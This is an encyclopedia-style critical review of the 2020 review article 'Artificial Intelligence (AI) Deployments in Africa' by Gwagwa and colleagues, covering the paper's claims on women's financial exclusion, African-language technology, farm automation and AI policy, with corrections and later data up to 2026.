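# "Artificial Intelligence (AI) Deployments in Africa" (2020) by Arthur Gwagwa and co-authors

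## How the paper was made and what it surveyed, 2015 to 2020

*Artificial Intelligence (AI) Deployments in Africa* (2020) is a 28-page review article by Arthur Gwagwa, Erika Kraemer-Mbula, Nagla Rizk, Isaac Rutenberg and Jeremy de Beer. It appeared on 15 December 2020 in *The African Journal of Information and Communication*, an open-access journal from the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg. The authors reviewed published work on where organisations were using AI in Africa, who stood to gain or lose, and how governments had responded. They argued that AI would support social and economic inclusion only if policymakers attended to gender equity, cultural and linguistic diversity, and changes in the labour market.

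The article contains no new data. Its authors warn in their first sentence that data on African AI were scarce and that much of the available information was anecdotal.

### Authors, funders and journal

Two of the five authors were economists: Kraemer-Mbula, a professor at the University of Johannesburg, and Rizk, a professor at The American University in Cairo. De Beer was a law professor at the University of Ottawa. Rutenberg directed the Centre for Intellectual Property and Information Technology Law (CIPIT), a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, and Gwagwa was a senior research fellow there.

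They did the study under Open African Innovation Research (Open AIR), a partnership of five African institutions and the University of Ottawa. De Beer was its co-founding director, and Kraemer-Mbula, Rizk and Rutenberg sat on its steering committee. In *Collaborative Innovation in African Settings* (2020), their introduction to the journal issue, de Beer, Kraemer-Mbula and colleagues describe a network with researchers in more than 20 African countries. Its members study how collaborative innovation can help businesses grow, and which rules on knowledge would spread the benefits widely. Their main methods are case studies, action-based research and building theory from field data.

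Open AIR funded the paper together with two Canadian bodies that also fund Open AIR, the Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council (SSHRC) and the International Development Research Centre (IDRC). The paper takes one of its two analytical frameworks from a white paper published by the IDRC, so some of the literature it reviews came from one of its funders.

An earlier version went to We Robot, a conference that the University of Ottawa hosted online in September 2020. The article was then published as the first of six in a thematic issue, which received editorial and financial support from Open AIR, its authors' own network. De Beer edited the issue with Tobias Schonwetter of the University of Cape Town. The article was peer reviewed, but the issue lists its eight reviewers together rather than by article. One of them, Caroline Wanjiru Muchiri, had co-written another of the six articles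 with Rutenberg.

### What counts as AI

The authors quote several definitions of AI without choosing among them. Matthew Smith and Sujaya Neupane, in their 2018 white paper for the IDRC, limit the term to systems that can learn or be taught to make decisions and predictions within specific contexts. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives set by people.

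The authors count automated decision-making, the use of algorithms to make or support decisions about people, among AI's core elements. One layer of such a system is a model of the decision, which might specify which facts about a loan applicant should count and by how much. The other is the set of algorithms that turns the model into code. Public authorities use these systems in procurement and in decisions about money, health and liberty, and the authors stress that the consequences can affect the weakest members of society.

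These definitions are broad, which matters because several of the examples concern digital businesses in which AI plays a small or unstated part.

### The survey of uses and risks

On AI's benefits, the authors rely mostly on two earlier surveys. A 2017 World Wide Web Foundation report supplied examples from Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa in health, agriculture, financial technology, public transport and translation. The second survey, by Smith and Neupane, added examples from Uganda and Ethiopia, as well as point-of-care diagnostic tests, crop monitoring, water management and wildlife conservation. UN Global Pulse, a United Nations data initiative, had tested language software on Somali social media posts relevant to peacebuilding, and on Ugandan radio broadcasts to detect signs of coming conflict. Google's AI laboratory in Accra was experimenting with algorithms small enough to run on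 a mobile phone. The authors also cite Hello Tractor, an app through which Nigerian farmers hire tractors.

These are mostly reports that someone built or tried a system. The authors give no figures for how many farmers or patients the systems reached, or how well they worked.

The authors list foreign ownership first among the risks. Jumia, an online marketplace in Nigeria, had become largely foreign-owned around the time of its stock market listing, and critics said that such deals stifled home-grown technology firms. A second worry was that AI systems suited local conditions poorly. Little AI research was done on the continent, so most systems came from elsewhere and were designed with little regard for local culture and infrastructure. The authors also report that governments in Ethiopia and Zimbabwe were using AI to control citizens.

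They borrow the phrase "algorithmic colonization" for the pattern as a whole from Birhane (2019), who accuses startups of "importing and imposing AI systems" in the subtitle of the magazine essay *The Algorithmic Colonization of Africa*. They also cite two similar terms from other writers, "data colonialism" and "digital colonialism". They report that people increasingly saw foreign AI tools in these terms, but they do not test whether the comparison with colonial rule holds.

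### Two examples traced to their sources

The authors call Hello Tractor "IBM's mobile open source Hello Tractor platform" and write that it was providing AI-based access to tractors, citing an IBM blog post of 11 December 2018. In a press release of the same day, IBM (2018) called Hello Tractor a start-up that had launched its own mobile platform in 2014. The app pooled farmers' requests for ploughing and similar work, matched them with tractors and operators, and tracked each machine's hours and the area it covered.

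IBM's research laboratory in Nairobi joined later to add machine learning, which was meant to forecast crop yields, build credit scores from the forecasts, predict when tractors would need maintenance and advise farmers on what to plant and when. A pilot of these services was due to start in the first half of 2019. Nigerian farmers could already hire a tractor through the app in 2018, but the AI was still a plan. IBM was a partner, not the owner, and the release doesn't describe the platform as open source. The paper's reference list includes a magazine article whose title calls Hello Tractor a startup, but the text never cites it. The mistake is small, but it credits a multinational with a start-up's service in a paper partly about who owns technology in Africa.

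Gwagwa and colleagues write that a 2018 study of East African startups found that 90% of funding had gone to foreign founders. Their source is David Pilling's Financial Times article *Are Tech Companies Africa's New Colonialists?* (2019), which gives the figure without naming the study. The figure probably comes from Village Capital, a venture capital firm. According to the World Economic Forum's *Impact investment favours expats over African entrepreneurs* (2019), the firm found that a handful of businesses with expatriate founders had received 90% of the money invested in East Africa in 2015–2016.

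Village Capital's president, Ross Baird, made a narrower claim in a VentureBeat article with Dave Kim of the Gates Foundation. They wrote that 90% of disclosed investments over two years had gone to startups with "one or more European or North American founders". A company with two Kenyan founders and one American would count. Baird and Kim also reported that three startups had taken 72% of East African venture capital, so a few large deals could have changed the result substantially. According to Digest Africa, the firm released its report on digital financial services in June 2017, not 2018. If this is the study Pilling meant, the 90% figure covers disclosed deals over two years, probably in one industry.

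Gwagwa and colleagues also changed Pilling's next sentence in their review. Pilling reported complaints that foreign companies used a false African identity to raise capital, but the review refers to "Foreign AI companies".

Later research supports the general point about foreign capital, though it uses different measures. In *Startups in Africa*, Colonnelli, Cruz and colleagues (2026) matched records of venture capital deals from 2010 to 2024 with founders' education and careers. About 80% of the deals involved at least one foreign investor. About two thirds of the funded founders were foreign or had studied or worked outside Africa, and many of these founders were African. Foreign and foreign-connected startups did not systematically do better after they were funded, so it is unlikely that investors were simply picking the stronger firms. According to the Global Private Capital Association,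 52% of the capital invested in Kenyan startups in 2022 went to teams with no African founder.

The gap may be narrowing. Kabengele and Hahn (2025), in *Venture capital funding in Africa*, interviewed 37 investors and entrepreneurs and compared 335 financial technology startups. Investors at first favoured non-African founders, partly because they trusted people who resembled them. African-led firms later gained ground but still had to meet stricter conditions to raise large sums. All of this evidence concerns startups in general or financial technology, not AI companies specifically.

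### From two taxonomies to three topics

The authors began by reading about both rich and poor countries in journal articles, books, conference papers, web sources, and reports from industry and intergovernmental bodies. They add that Open AIR case studies since 2015 "broadly informed" the analysis, but don't say which ones.

Gwagwa and co-authors name no databases, search terms, date limits or rules for accepting and rejecting sources, so nobody can repeat their search to check it. A review of this kind can show that a use or a harm exists somewhere and put scattered examples in a useful order, but it cannot show how common either is, whether the examples are typical, or whether contrary evidence went unread. The reference list does not make up for the missing search details, since it includes works that the text never cites, such as a 2020 article on AI in African healthcare.

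To organise what they had read, the authors combined two existing lists. The first was a set of five policy challenges that Ryan Calo, an American law professor, had published in 2017. Because Calo wrote with rich countries in mind, they added the four risks that Smith and Neupane had identified for developing countries. They found three items that appeared on both lists.

| Calo's policy challenges (2017) | Smith and Neupane's risks (2018) | Treatment by Gwagwa and colleagues |
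|---|---|---|
| Justice and equity | Fairness, bias and accountability | Kept |
| Privacy and power | Surveillance and loss of privacy | Set aside |
| Taxation and displacement of labour | Job and tax revenue loss through automation | Kept, without the tax question |
| Use of force | No counterpart | Dropped |
| Safety and certification | No counterpart | Dropped |
| No counterpart | Undermining democracy and political self-determination | Dropped |

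This procedure works against its own purpose. The authors brought in the second list to make sure that they considered the developing world properly, but because they kept only the items that both lists shared, it could only remove topics from Calo's. This step removed the threat to democracy and self-determination, the one risk that Smith and Neupane had and Calo lacked, and the authors do not comment on the loss.

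Gwagwa and his co-authors next reduced three themes to two, equity and labour, which they judged most central to AI's implications in Africa. Within equity, they chose gender and cultural and linguistic diversity from what they call "numerous dimensions", without giving a reason. The result therefore depended partly on the lists and partly on the authors' judgement, and perhaps their expertise.

### Why privacy was left out

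Privacy and surveillance met the test of appearing on both lists, but the authors set them aside in a parenthesis. They call both issues important but write that it is "less clear that they require distinctly African policy approaches". They thought equity and labour would certainly need such approaches.

This has some merit. States in every region monitor their citizens, and Privacy International's *Global Report on the Authoritarian use of Technology* finds that technology is eroding human rights in democracies as well as under authoritarian governments. A country can also adopt much of its privacy law from elsewhere, and a short review had to leave something out.

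But algorithmic bias and automation are worldwide problems too. The authors kept those because African conditions, such as widespread informal work and languages with little digital text, change their effects and what might fix them. Surveillance deserved the same test, and the paper's introduction had the material for it. It cites a 2018 piece by Gwagwa on Ethiopia's cyber capabilities and an article on how a biometric identity scheme and China's AI ambitions disrupted Zimbabwe's 2018 election. At least one of the five authors knew the subject well, since Gwagwa had also written in 2018, with Lisa Garbe, about Chinese exports of AI to Africa.

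Those cases point to a regional problem in which governments buy foreign systems that they can use against their opponents. Later studies have estimated the spending. The Institute of Development Studies' *African nations spending $1bn a year on harmful surveillance of citizens* (2023) covers Nigeria, Ghana, Morocco, Malawi and Zambia, whose suppliers were in the United States, Britain, China, the European Union and Israel. In March 2026 the British institute reported that 11 African governments had spent at least US$2 billion on Chinese "smart city" products, such as AI-enabled cameras and control centres, according to Inter Press Service's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026). Biometric Update's *Smart City projects in 11 African countries reveal major digital authoritarianism risks* lists Zimbabwe among the 11 countries, but not Ethiopia. Wairagala Wakabi,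 who co-edited the institute's 2026 report, told CIVICUS that governments were using the systems to monitor dissent.

Spending figures from eleven countries cannot represent all of Africa or measure abuse. Still, a government that imports its surveillance systems needs rules on public purchasing and on what foreign suppliers may do with the data. A privacy law written for a country that produces these systems may not contain such rules. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) rates the risk of misuse as high because many African leaders have a poor record of tolerating opposition, citing, for example, activists' fears about facial recognition cameras in Bulawayo, Zimbabwe. In June 2026, the Media Institute of Southern Africa warned in a statement on allAfrica, *Implications of Zimbabwe's National AI Strategy On Freedom of Expression* (2026), that parts of the new strategy would enable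 surveillance and lead people to censor themselves.

The authors' reason for leaving out privacy is therefore weak, though the choice may still have been sensible for an article of this length. The omission also leaves a gap in their argument, because most of the African laws and treaties they list deal with data protection or cybersecurity, and the article has no analysis of surveillance to judge them against.

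## The argument of December 2020: women, languages and work

Gwagwa and colleagues set privacy aside and consider the remaining subjects of women, languages and work. They expect local conditions to worsen how technology designed elsewhere affects women and speakers of African languages. They expect those conditions to reduce the effects on farm workers, because low wages and small farms give employers little reason to buy robots.

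### Women: from missing papers to a refused loan

The authors begin with encouraging examples. Sub-Saharan Africa had the world's highest rate of female entrepreneurs in a 2017 Mastercard index, at 27%, and women owned about 35% of businesses in Uganda and Botswana. In 2018 a coding initiative signed up 80 girls from 34 African countries within ten days. Most of the examples concern digital skills or business in general rather than AI. Two are more closely related to AI. SingularityNET, an AI start-up, was hiring African women as engineers, and Egyptian women had begun to drive for ride-hailing platforms, which the authors count as adopting AI.

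Their argument about harm is more developed. Banks must check who their customers are, and in Uganda many women could not open accounts because they had no identity papers or utility bills. A woman without an account has no record of deposits or repayments, so a lender whose algorithm relies on such records may turn her down. This is an allocative harm, in which a system withholds a resource or opportunity, such as credit, from a group.

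Nagla Rizk, one of the five authors, had named two problems with data about women. "Data blur" is detail lost when statisticians combine figures. If, say, 50% of men and 10% of women have bank accounts, a combined figure of 30% hides the difference. "Data blindness" is the failure to record some people and activities at all. Informal workers are the main example, and informal jobs made up 92% of women's employment in Sub-Saharan Africa. Publishing separate figures for men and women would fix data blur but not data blindness, because nobody collected the missing data.

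The paper reports that 91.7% of Egyptian women had no bank account in 2014, so data from banks could cover only about 83 of every 1,000 women. Those 83 were probably richer than average and more likely to have formal jobs. An algorithm trained on their data could easily be wrong about the other 917.

The argument is weakest on how much of the harm comes from AI. A bank that demands a utility bill excludes women before any algorithm processes their data, and a human loan officer might refuse them too. An algorithm adds to the harm if it replaces someone who would have looked at other evidence, or if governments use the same incomplete data to allocate housing and subsidies, as the authors fear. An algorithm could also help, since the credit scores that IBM planned to build from Hello Tractor's harvest forecasts would not have required a bank history. The authors cite no lender whose algorithm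 turned women down. To show that one did, researchers would have to compare refusals and repayments among men and women with similar finances.

Two of their statistics also conflict. They write that women make up 60% of the 400 million Africans without digital financial services, which is 240 million women. In the next sentence they say roughly 35 million women in Sub-Saharan Africa are excluded from financial services. The definitions and regions differ, but not by enough to explain a sevenfold gap. The smaller figure is almost certainly too low, since about half of the region's women, well over 100 million people, still had no account in 2024.

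Women's access has improved since, though unevenly. In 2024, 52% of women in sub-Saharan Africa had a financial account, compared with 64% of men, according to FinDev Gateway's *Financial Inclusion in Sub-Saharan Africa*. This gap of 12 percentage points is more than twice the 5-point average for low- and middle-income countries reported in the World Bank's *The power of payments*. CGAP, a research partnership on financial inclusion, finds that the region's gap is concentrated in low-income countries such as Mali and Togo, while Ghana and Senegal have halved theirs.

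Mobile money, which lets people store and send money by phone, could give women without a bank account another kind of data trail. About 40% of adults in Sub-Saharan Africa had a mobile money account in 2024, up 13 points in three years. But men gained more than women. *Progress in closing the mobile money gender gap has stalled*, from the mobile operators' association GSMA, reports a gender gap of 25%, five points wider than in 2021. GSMA measures the gap relative to men's rate of ownership, so its figure is not comparable with the 12 points above. The gap narrowed in about two thirds of the 29 markets surveyed, but in Togo it rose from 23% to 43% because more men than women opened accounts. A lender that switched from bank records to mobile money records would therefore still know less about women than about men.

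Gwagwa and colleagues also stress that gender is only one form of inequality, and later data on phone ownership support this. The World Bank's *The Global Findex 2025* (2025) reports that women in low- and middle-income countries are less likely than men to own a phone, but that income makes a bigger difference than gender. A policy aimed at women in general could therefore miss the people with the fewest records, who are poor women and, in many places, poor men.

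### Languages: too little text, and the wrong percentage

Software learns a language from examples, and most African languages have few in digital form. Marivate, Sefara and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating an approach for low resource language dataset creation, curation and classification*, gathered news headlines in two South African languages from the Facebook pages of radio stations. They ended up with 219 headlines in Setswana and 491 in Sepedi, whereas one English collection held nearly 497,000 news articles. The Setswana headlines were so few and so unbalanced that models trained on them could do little more than tell "general news" from "other".

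The languages themselves add to the difficulty. Orife, Kreutzer and colleagues (2020), in *Masakhane*, point to tone, word structure and code-switching:

- In Yoruba, *ọkọ* can mean a husband, a hoe or a vehicle, depending on the pitch of the second syllable. People often leave out the tone marks when they type, so software has to guess from context.
- The single Swahili word *ninakupenda* means "I love you", and a change of subject, tense or object produces a different word. A model trained on little Swahili will never have seen many of these forms.
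- Many Africans switch between languages within a conversation or even a sentence, which confuses software built to handle one language at a time.

For these reasons, a method that works in English may fail in an African language. In *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*, Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020) give the example of a system that matched English sentences with their translations. Its error rate was 7.8% for Arabic and 60.7% for Amharic, although the two languages belong to the same family. They link the difference to nine grammatical features of Amharic that better-resourced languages lack. Amharic also had far less data, so grammar may explain only part of the difference.

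Gwagwa and colleagues write that an estimated 17% of the world's languages are low-resource, meaning that too little digital text or speech exists to train language software well. This figure is wrong. They took it from Marivate and colleagues, who describe research, in a sentence that is hard to follow, as "neglecting 17% out of the world's language categories label as low-resource". Marivate and colleagues cite Strassel and Tracey (2016), but *LORELEI Language Packs* describes language data for use in disasters and gives no such percentage.

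The true share is much higher. Orife and colleagues count 2,144 African languages among the world's 7,111. These alone make up 30%, and nearly all of them are short of data. Joshi and colleagues sorted about 2,500 languages by the number of labelled datasets in two large catalogues and by the size of their Wikipedia editions. They put 88% in the lowest class, which has virtually no digital text to learn from. About a billion people speak those languages. The correction strengthens the argument of Gwagwa and colleagues, who had understated the problem several-fold.

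The main remedy they describe is Masakhane, an online community founded in 2019 to build machine translation for African languages. It gave volunteers a ready-made program that ran on a free online processor, so people without degrees or expensive computers could train a translation model for a language of their choice. Gwagwa and colleagues report 35 translation results for over 29 languages by February 2020. Orife and colleagues, who belonged to the project, report 30 results for 28 languages, from 25 contributors, as of 14 February. The higher figures may come from a later count on the project's website.

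These results were a first step towards working translators. The program came with a collection of Jehovah's Witnesses texts, and the project also took its test sentences from that collection. A model could score well on these sentences and still fail on a medical leaflet or a text message.

### How well recent models handle African languages

General-purpose language models have since changed the problem, because one model can now attempt hundreds of languages. Researchers test these models with benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with known answers. For *Where Are We?* (2025), Adebara, Toyin and colleagues assembled a benchmark called Sahara from 30 existing datasets and tested 13 models on 16 tasks. Sahara covers 517 African languages, but only one task, identifying the language of a text, includes them all. The next widest task, translation, covers 29.

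The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 38.85. That average combines percentages of correct answers with scores for translations and summaries, so it is not the share of answers the model got right. Claude answered 85% of reading comprehension questions correctly but only 22% of mathematical word problems, and no model identified the language of a text more than 21% of the time. Models also translated into English better than out of it, so they could help an English speaker read Hausa more than they could help a Hausa speaker read the English-language internet, which was one of Masakhane's original aims.

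In October 2026 Masakhane researchers published a broader comparison in *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026). It found that African languages had the lowest average scores of any world region. On three tasks that involved recognising or understanding text, OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 77.5% in African languages and 85.5% in those of South-East Asia, the next lowest region. The researchers also compared English with 14 African languages on the AfroBench-Lite benchmark. GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, did best, with an overall average of 81.0 in English and 67.0 in the African languages.

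| Task (GPT-4.1) | English | Average of 14 African languages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising what a user wants | 87.8 | 84.4 | 3.4 |
| Sorting texts by topic | 89.7 | 84.8 | 4.9 |
| Reading comprehension | 73.9 | 64.8 | 9.1 |
| General knowledge | 71.4 | 60.2 | 11.2 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 88.5 | 67.5 | 21.0 |
| Mathematics | 82.4 | 59.9 | 22.5 |

The gap is small for sorting but large for reasoning. Such a model could direct customers' messages to the right department almost as well in Swahili as in English, but a pupil who asked for help with mathematics would get noticeably worse answers in Swahili. The 14 languages include some of Africa's largest, such as Hausa, Amharic and Yoruba, so the average is a poor guide to the roughly 2,000 others. The models in both studies date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones probably score higher.

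Text in African languages is still scarce. It makes up less than 0.5% of FineWeb2, a large collection of non-English web pages for training models, while French alone makes up 7%. In June 2025, only 53 African languages had an active Wikipedia edition.

Gwagwa and colleagues blame technology developed in the Global North for marginalising these languages, while Adebara and colleagues place much of the responsibility on African governments. Nigeria, for example, recognises three of its 512 indigenous languages at regional level and conducts official business in English, so public bodies and major newspapers produce little text in the other indigenous languages. Officially recognised languages also tend to have more speakers, which makes it hard to tell how much of the shortage of text is due to policy. Still, governments can publish their own documents in more languages without waiting for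 foreign companies.

### Who would own the culture

Gwagwa and co-authors connect language to a wider fear about culture, which they take from a 2018 UNESCO report by Octavio Kulesz, an Argentine digital publisher. Cetic.br, a Brazilian research centre, later reprinted the report. Kulesz describes how a large platform might offer artists or publishers a cheap service, use it to collect data, and then take over their part of the business. Eventually a few companies could create, produce and distribute cultural goods based on each user's past behaviour, enclosing people in a "perfect bubble". Machine-learning experts in Silicon Valley or Tianjin would then design African clothing in place of Cameroonians and Nigerians.

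Kulesz presents this as what would happen if certain trends continued, and Gwagwa and colleagues rightly call it a worst case. The evidence was thin in 2018. It included Spotify hiring an expert in computer-generated music, and Amazon and IBM developing tools to design clothes. Kulesz also saw benefits that Gwagwa and colleagues leave out, such as tools that let people who can't play an instrument compose music.

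Better language software would not remove this worry and might increase it. In both sets of tests, the best models for African languages came from American companies that keep their models private. If Yoruba speakers use these products to write, translate and search, they will have better software in their language, but foreign firms will control more of the tools that Yoruba writers and publishers depend on. Masakhane addresses both the lack of good software and foreign control by publishing its data and code, though its 2020 models were far smaller.

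### Work: occupations, tasks and farm robots

The labour argument begins with a 2013 forecast by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University, who estimated that 47% of American workers were in occupations that machines had at least a 70% chance of taking over within a decade or so. In 2016 the World Bank applied their method to developing countries, including Nigeria, Ethiopia and South Africa, and warned that a larger share of occupations there could face significant automation.

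Gwagwa and colleagues doubt these predictions because the predictions treat each occupation as a single unit. Most jobs combine several tasks. A shop assistant may count stock, take payments and calm an angry customer, and software that counts the stock leaves the other two tasks in place. They draw on a 2003 study by David Autor and colleagues, which separated routine tasks from non-routine ones. Earlier computers mostly replaced routine work, so jobs for clerks and machine operators declined while both highly paid and low-paid jobs grew, a pattern economists call polarisation.

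Their African example, South Africa, only partly fits the pattern of polarisation. The share of workers in middle-skilled jobs fell sharply between 1995 and 2012, but the share in low-skilled jobs, which should have risen, also fell, though less. South African workers who lost a clerical or factory job could not count on finding a less skilled one, so their prospects were worse than the theory suggests.

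The most original part of the labour argument concerns farming. Agriculture employed about 54% of workers in Sub-Saharan Africa, and more than 70% in some countries. The authors expect AI analysis, such as forecasting the weather or calculating how much fertiliser a field needs, to raise harvests without replacing workers, and perhaps to create a need for more of them. Robots that weed and pick crops do compete with workers, but the authors expect less damage than in rich countries, because African farm wages are low and farms of two hectares or less hold 40% of the region's farmland.

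As an invented example, suppose a robot costs $20,000 and does 2,000 days of work before it wears out. Each day of work costs $10, so the robot saves money only where the daily wage is above $10. At a wage of $4, the farmer would save $8,000 in wages and lose $12,000 overall. At $80, the farmer would save $160,000 in wages. Farm size also matters. A small farm that needs 100 days of weeding a year would take 20 years to get full use out of the robot, while a large farm with 300 days of work a year would take less than seven.

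The argument about wages is stronger than the one about farm size. Farms larger than two hectares hold the other 60% of the land, and the biggest could make full use of a robot. But many may be only slightly larger than two hectares, so the 60% does not measure how much land is ready for automation. Small farmers can also share machines, as in the paper's example of Hello Tractor, and if 20 farmers hire the same robot, the size of each farm matters much less.

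Low wages would still protect jobs, but only while robots remain expensive. If the price in the example fell to $5,000, the robot would save money at any wage above $2.50. The paper's conclusion that the harm "could" be substantially smaller than in rich countries is reasonable for the robots of 2020, but it depends on a prediction about prices and gives no lasting reason to expect farm jobs to be safe.

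They are also hopeful about informal work, which accounts for more than 85% of employment in Africa. They cite Uber and Airbnb as examples of informal entrepreneurs using digital technology to find niches, but give no figures for earnings or hours. A page earlier, they warn that data and sensors let employers monitor workers more closely. Uber is an awkward example after that warning, because ride-hailing platforms also monitor their drivers and usually set their fares.

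The paper leaves out the jobs that AI companies themselves create. When it came out, firms in Nairobi already employed people to label images and text for training models, and to remove violent or abusive posts, for foreign clients. The paper discusses outsourcing only as a threat, because employers can move work to countries with cheaper labour. But Kenyan data labellers have their jobs because of outsourcing, and the important questions for them are about pay, security and exposure to disturbing material.

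The paper also appeared two years before ChatGPT, and the line between routine and non-routine tasks has blurred since. Language models now draft letters and reports, work that would have been non-routine under the 2003 study's classification. Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues (2026), in *Making Generative AI Workable at Work*, interviewed 27 workers at 21 small and medium-sized businesses in Kenya and Nigeria about how they used such tools. Drafting had become easy, but making a draft good enough to send to a client was hard. Workers had to check facts, trace sources that turned out not to exist and correct the tools' errors about local institutions. Some tools also failed to understand local languages and accents, which added to their work.

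These accounts support the authors' preference for looking at tasks, since AI took over one part of a job and enlarged another. But the interviews took place between July and October 2023, with people already using the tools. They cannot show whether businesses later hired fewer staff, or whether better models have since reduced the checking.

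## African AI policy as the paper found it, and what followed to 2026

Gwagwa and colleagues write that the right AI policies are less clear than AI's benefits and challenges, and that it is also unclear whether countries, regional blocs, the African Union or global bodies should make them. They therefore describe what was happening at each of these levels in late 2020. They do not rank the measures they list or propose any of their own, including on women, languages and work.

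### Policy in late 2020

Gwagwa and co-authors found little national policy that dealt with AI directly. They credit Mauritius with the continent's first formal AI strategy, launched in December 2018. Kenya and Tunisia had set up task forces in the first half of that year. South Africa and Uganda followed in April 2019 with bodies on the "fourth industrial revolution", and Egypt's AI council first met in February 2020. A task force did not always lead to a policy. Kenya's task force published its final report in July 2019, with arguments for and against regulating AI, but the government then said little more on the subject.

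Data protection laws were more common. According to a 2019 survey cited in the paper, 17 of the African Union's 55 members had a comprehensive one. The Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) adopted an act on personal data in 2010 that bound its members. Southern Africa had a model law and East Africa had a draft framework, but neither was binding.

The main continental treaty was the African Union's 2014 Convention on Cyber Security and Personal Data Protection, known as the Malabo Convention. Only eight states had ratified it by mid-2020. In October 2019, African communications ministers meeting in Sharm el-Sheikh called for a working group to study a common African position on AI.

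Most of these laws and treaties concern personal data, although the authors had set privacy aside as a theme. They justify the emphasis only when they discuss the European Union's data protection regulation, which they rightly say matters because many questions about AI involve data protection. Under the Malabo Convention, people should not face significant decisions based solely on automated processing of their data, and a refused loan could be such a decision. But the authors never make this connection. They report which countries had a data protection law without explaining whether it would help someone whose loan application an algorithm had rejected.

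The paper also lists programmes that trained researchers and policymakers. One was AI4D Africa, which in September 2020 was inviting bids for two AI policy research centres. Its funders included the IDRC, which had also funded the paper. AI4D later helped fund *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*.

### Why the authors favoured UNESCO's draft

Gwagwa and his co-authors call the OECD's 2019 principles on AI among the most influential globally, but the OECD has no African members. They criticise the Global Forum on AI for Humanity, which France hosted in late 2019, because it had no representatives from institutions in Africa or Latin America, and the only ones from Asia were from Japan.

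They saw more promise in UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. In November 2019 its members asked for a recommendation on the ethics of AI, and an expert group published a first draft in September 2020. The group had considered the results of a 2018 forum in Morocco on African AI and of an online consultation that Egypt hosted for Arab states. The draft also covered the paper's subjects, with gender, culture, and "economy and labour" among its ten policy areas.

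On gender, the draft said governments should keep stereotypes and discriminatory biases out of AI systems and encourage women's entrepreneurship with economic and regulatory incentives. It also encouraged governments to use AI to preserve endangered and indigenous languages, and asked them to study how translation software and voice assistants affect language, because these tools could reduce the use of local languages and dialects until some disappeared. This concern adds to the paper's argument, which is mostly about the lack of software in African languages. A Yoruba speaker with a good translator may have less reason to write in English, but an assistant that works in only one dialect could push speakers of other dialects towards that one.

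On economy and labour, the paper quotes a passage from the draft about monopolies. The draft would have governments prevent companies from monopolising AI data, research, technology or markets, and intervene where monopolies already exist. It noted that poorer countries were more exposed to exploitation by large technology companies. This is relevant to the paper's concern about foreign ownership, but the paper's labour argument is about farm wages and informal jobs, and it quotes nothing from the draft on either.

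Gwagwa and his co-authors expected the final UNESCO recommendation to be "a valuable standard-setting tool for African policymakers". This was a modest claim, since a UNESCO recommendation is not binding.

### What UNESCO and the African Union adopted

UNESCO's member states adopted the recommendation in November 2021, with an eleventh policy area on communication and information. Under its section on gender, governments should set aside public money for schemes that benefit women and include a gender action plan in their digital policies. These measures are easier to check than a general call for encouragement, because the money would appear in a government's budget.

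The adopted text is weaker on monopolies than the draft, because it calls for governments to prevent the abuse of dominant market positions rather than monopolies themselves. If one foreign company supplied nearly all the speech software for Hausa, a government would have had a reason to act at once under the draft, but under the adopted text it would need some sign of abuse, such as the company shutting out a local rival.

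In 2023 UNESCO published a method for assessing how ready a country is to apply the recommendation. It covers law, society and culture, the economy, science and education, and technical infrastructure. Morocco and Senegal are among the African countries that have completed an assessment. Each assessment describes the country's readiness and gives advice, which the government does not have to follow.

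The Malabo Convention entered into force on 8 June 2023, nearly nine years after its adoption, when Mauritania had supplied the last of the 15 ratifications it needed. It binds only the states that ratify it, and those 15 were little more than a quarter of the African Union's members. The ECOWAS act now covers fewer countries, because Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger left the bloc in January 2025. Burkina Faso and Mali do have their own data protection laws.

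In July 2024 the African Union endorsed a Continental AI Strategy. According to *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (Agbeyangi and Lukose, 2026), the strategy calls on member states to write national strategies, strengthen their institutions and develop ethical guidelines. It does not oblige them to do so. Before the 2020 paper appeared, the Morocco forum had already asked for a continental strategy in 2018, and the ministers at Sharm el-Sheikh had asked for work on a common position in 2019.

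African governments still have little part in some of the discussions that matter most. Only one African country belongs to the international network of government AI safety institutes, according to Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*

### Why the counts differ

About 39 of Africa's 54 countries now have data protection laws, according to Agbeyangi and Lukose, compared with 17 of 55 in the paper. Only part of this rise, from 31% to 72% in six years, is real, because the paper's figure was already out of date when it appeared. Its list of 17 leaves out Kenya and Uganda, which both passed laws in 2019, and Egypt, which passed one in 2020. Nigeria is among the countries that have passed laws since, with its Data Protection Act of 2023. The paper's total is 55 because the African Union counts the Sahrawi Republic, in Western Sahara, as a member.

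The existence of a law is also weak evidence of its quality. *Case Studies of AI Policy Development in Africa* (Diallo, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines Mauritius, Egypt, Kenya and Angola against their scores in the Government AI Readiness Index, a ranking by the British consultancy Oxford Insights. Mauritius ranked highest in Africa in 2022, but the paper found weaknesses in its data regulation that its score did not reflect.

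Gwagwa and colleagues used the 2020 edition of this index to name Africa's five leading countries. The 2022 edition had a serious flaw in its measure of open data, which came from a source that covered only 23 African states. The other states scored zero on this measure, however much data they published. If the 2020 edition treated missing data the same way, some countries outside the paper's top five may have ranked too low.

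Counts of AI strategies vary even more, because researchers disagree about what to include.

| Source | What it included | African countries named |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford University's AI Index for 2021, as described by Diallo and colleagues | Strategies completed or in development | Kenya and Tunisia |
| Diallo and colleagues | Published strategies missing from Stanford's list | Mauritius and Egypt |
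| Agbeyangi and Lukose | Examples of countries developing strategies | Egypt, Ghana, Kenya, Benin and Algeria |
| Iluobe and Selvan | Strategies and policy frameworks available by mid-2026 | 13 countries |

Stanford's list included Kenya, which then had a task force report but no strategy, and omitted Mauritius, which had published a strategy in 2018. The dates are uncertain too. Diallo and colleagues date Egypt's strategy to 2019, but the council responsible for writing it first met in February 2020, so the strategy probably came later.

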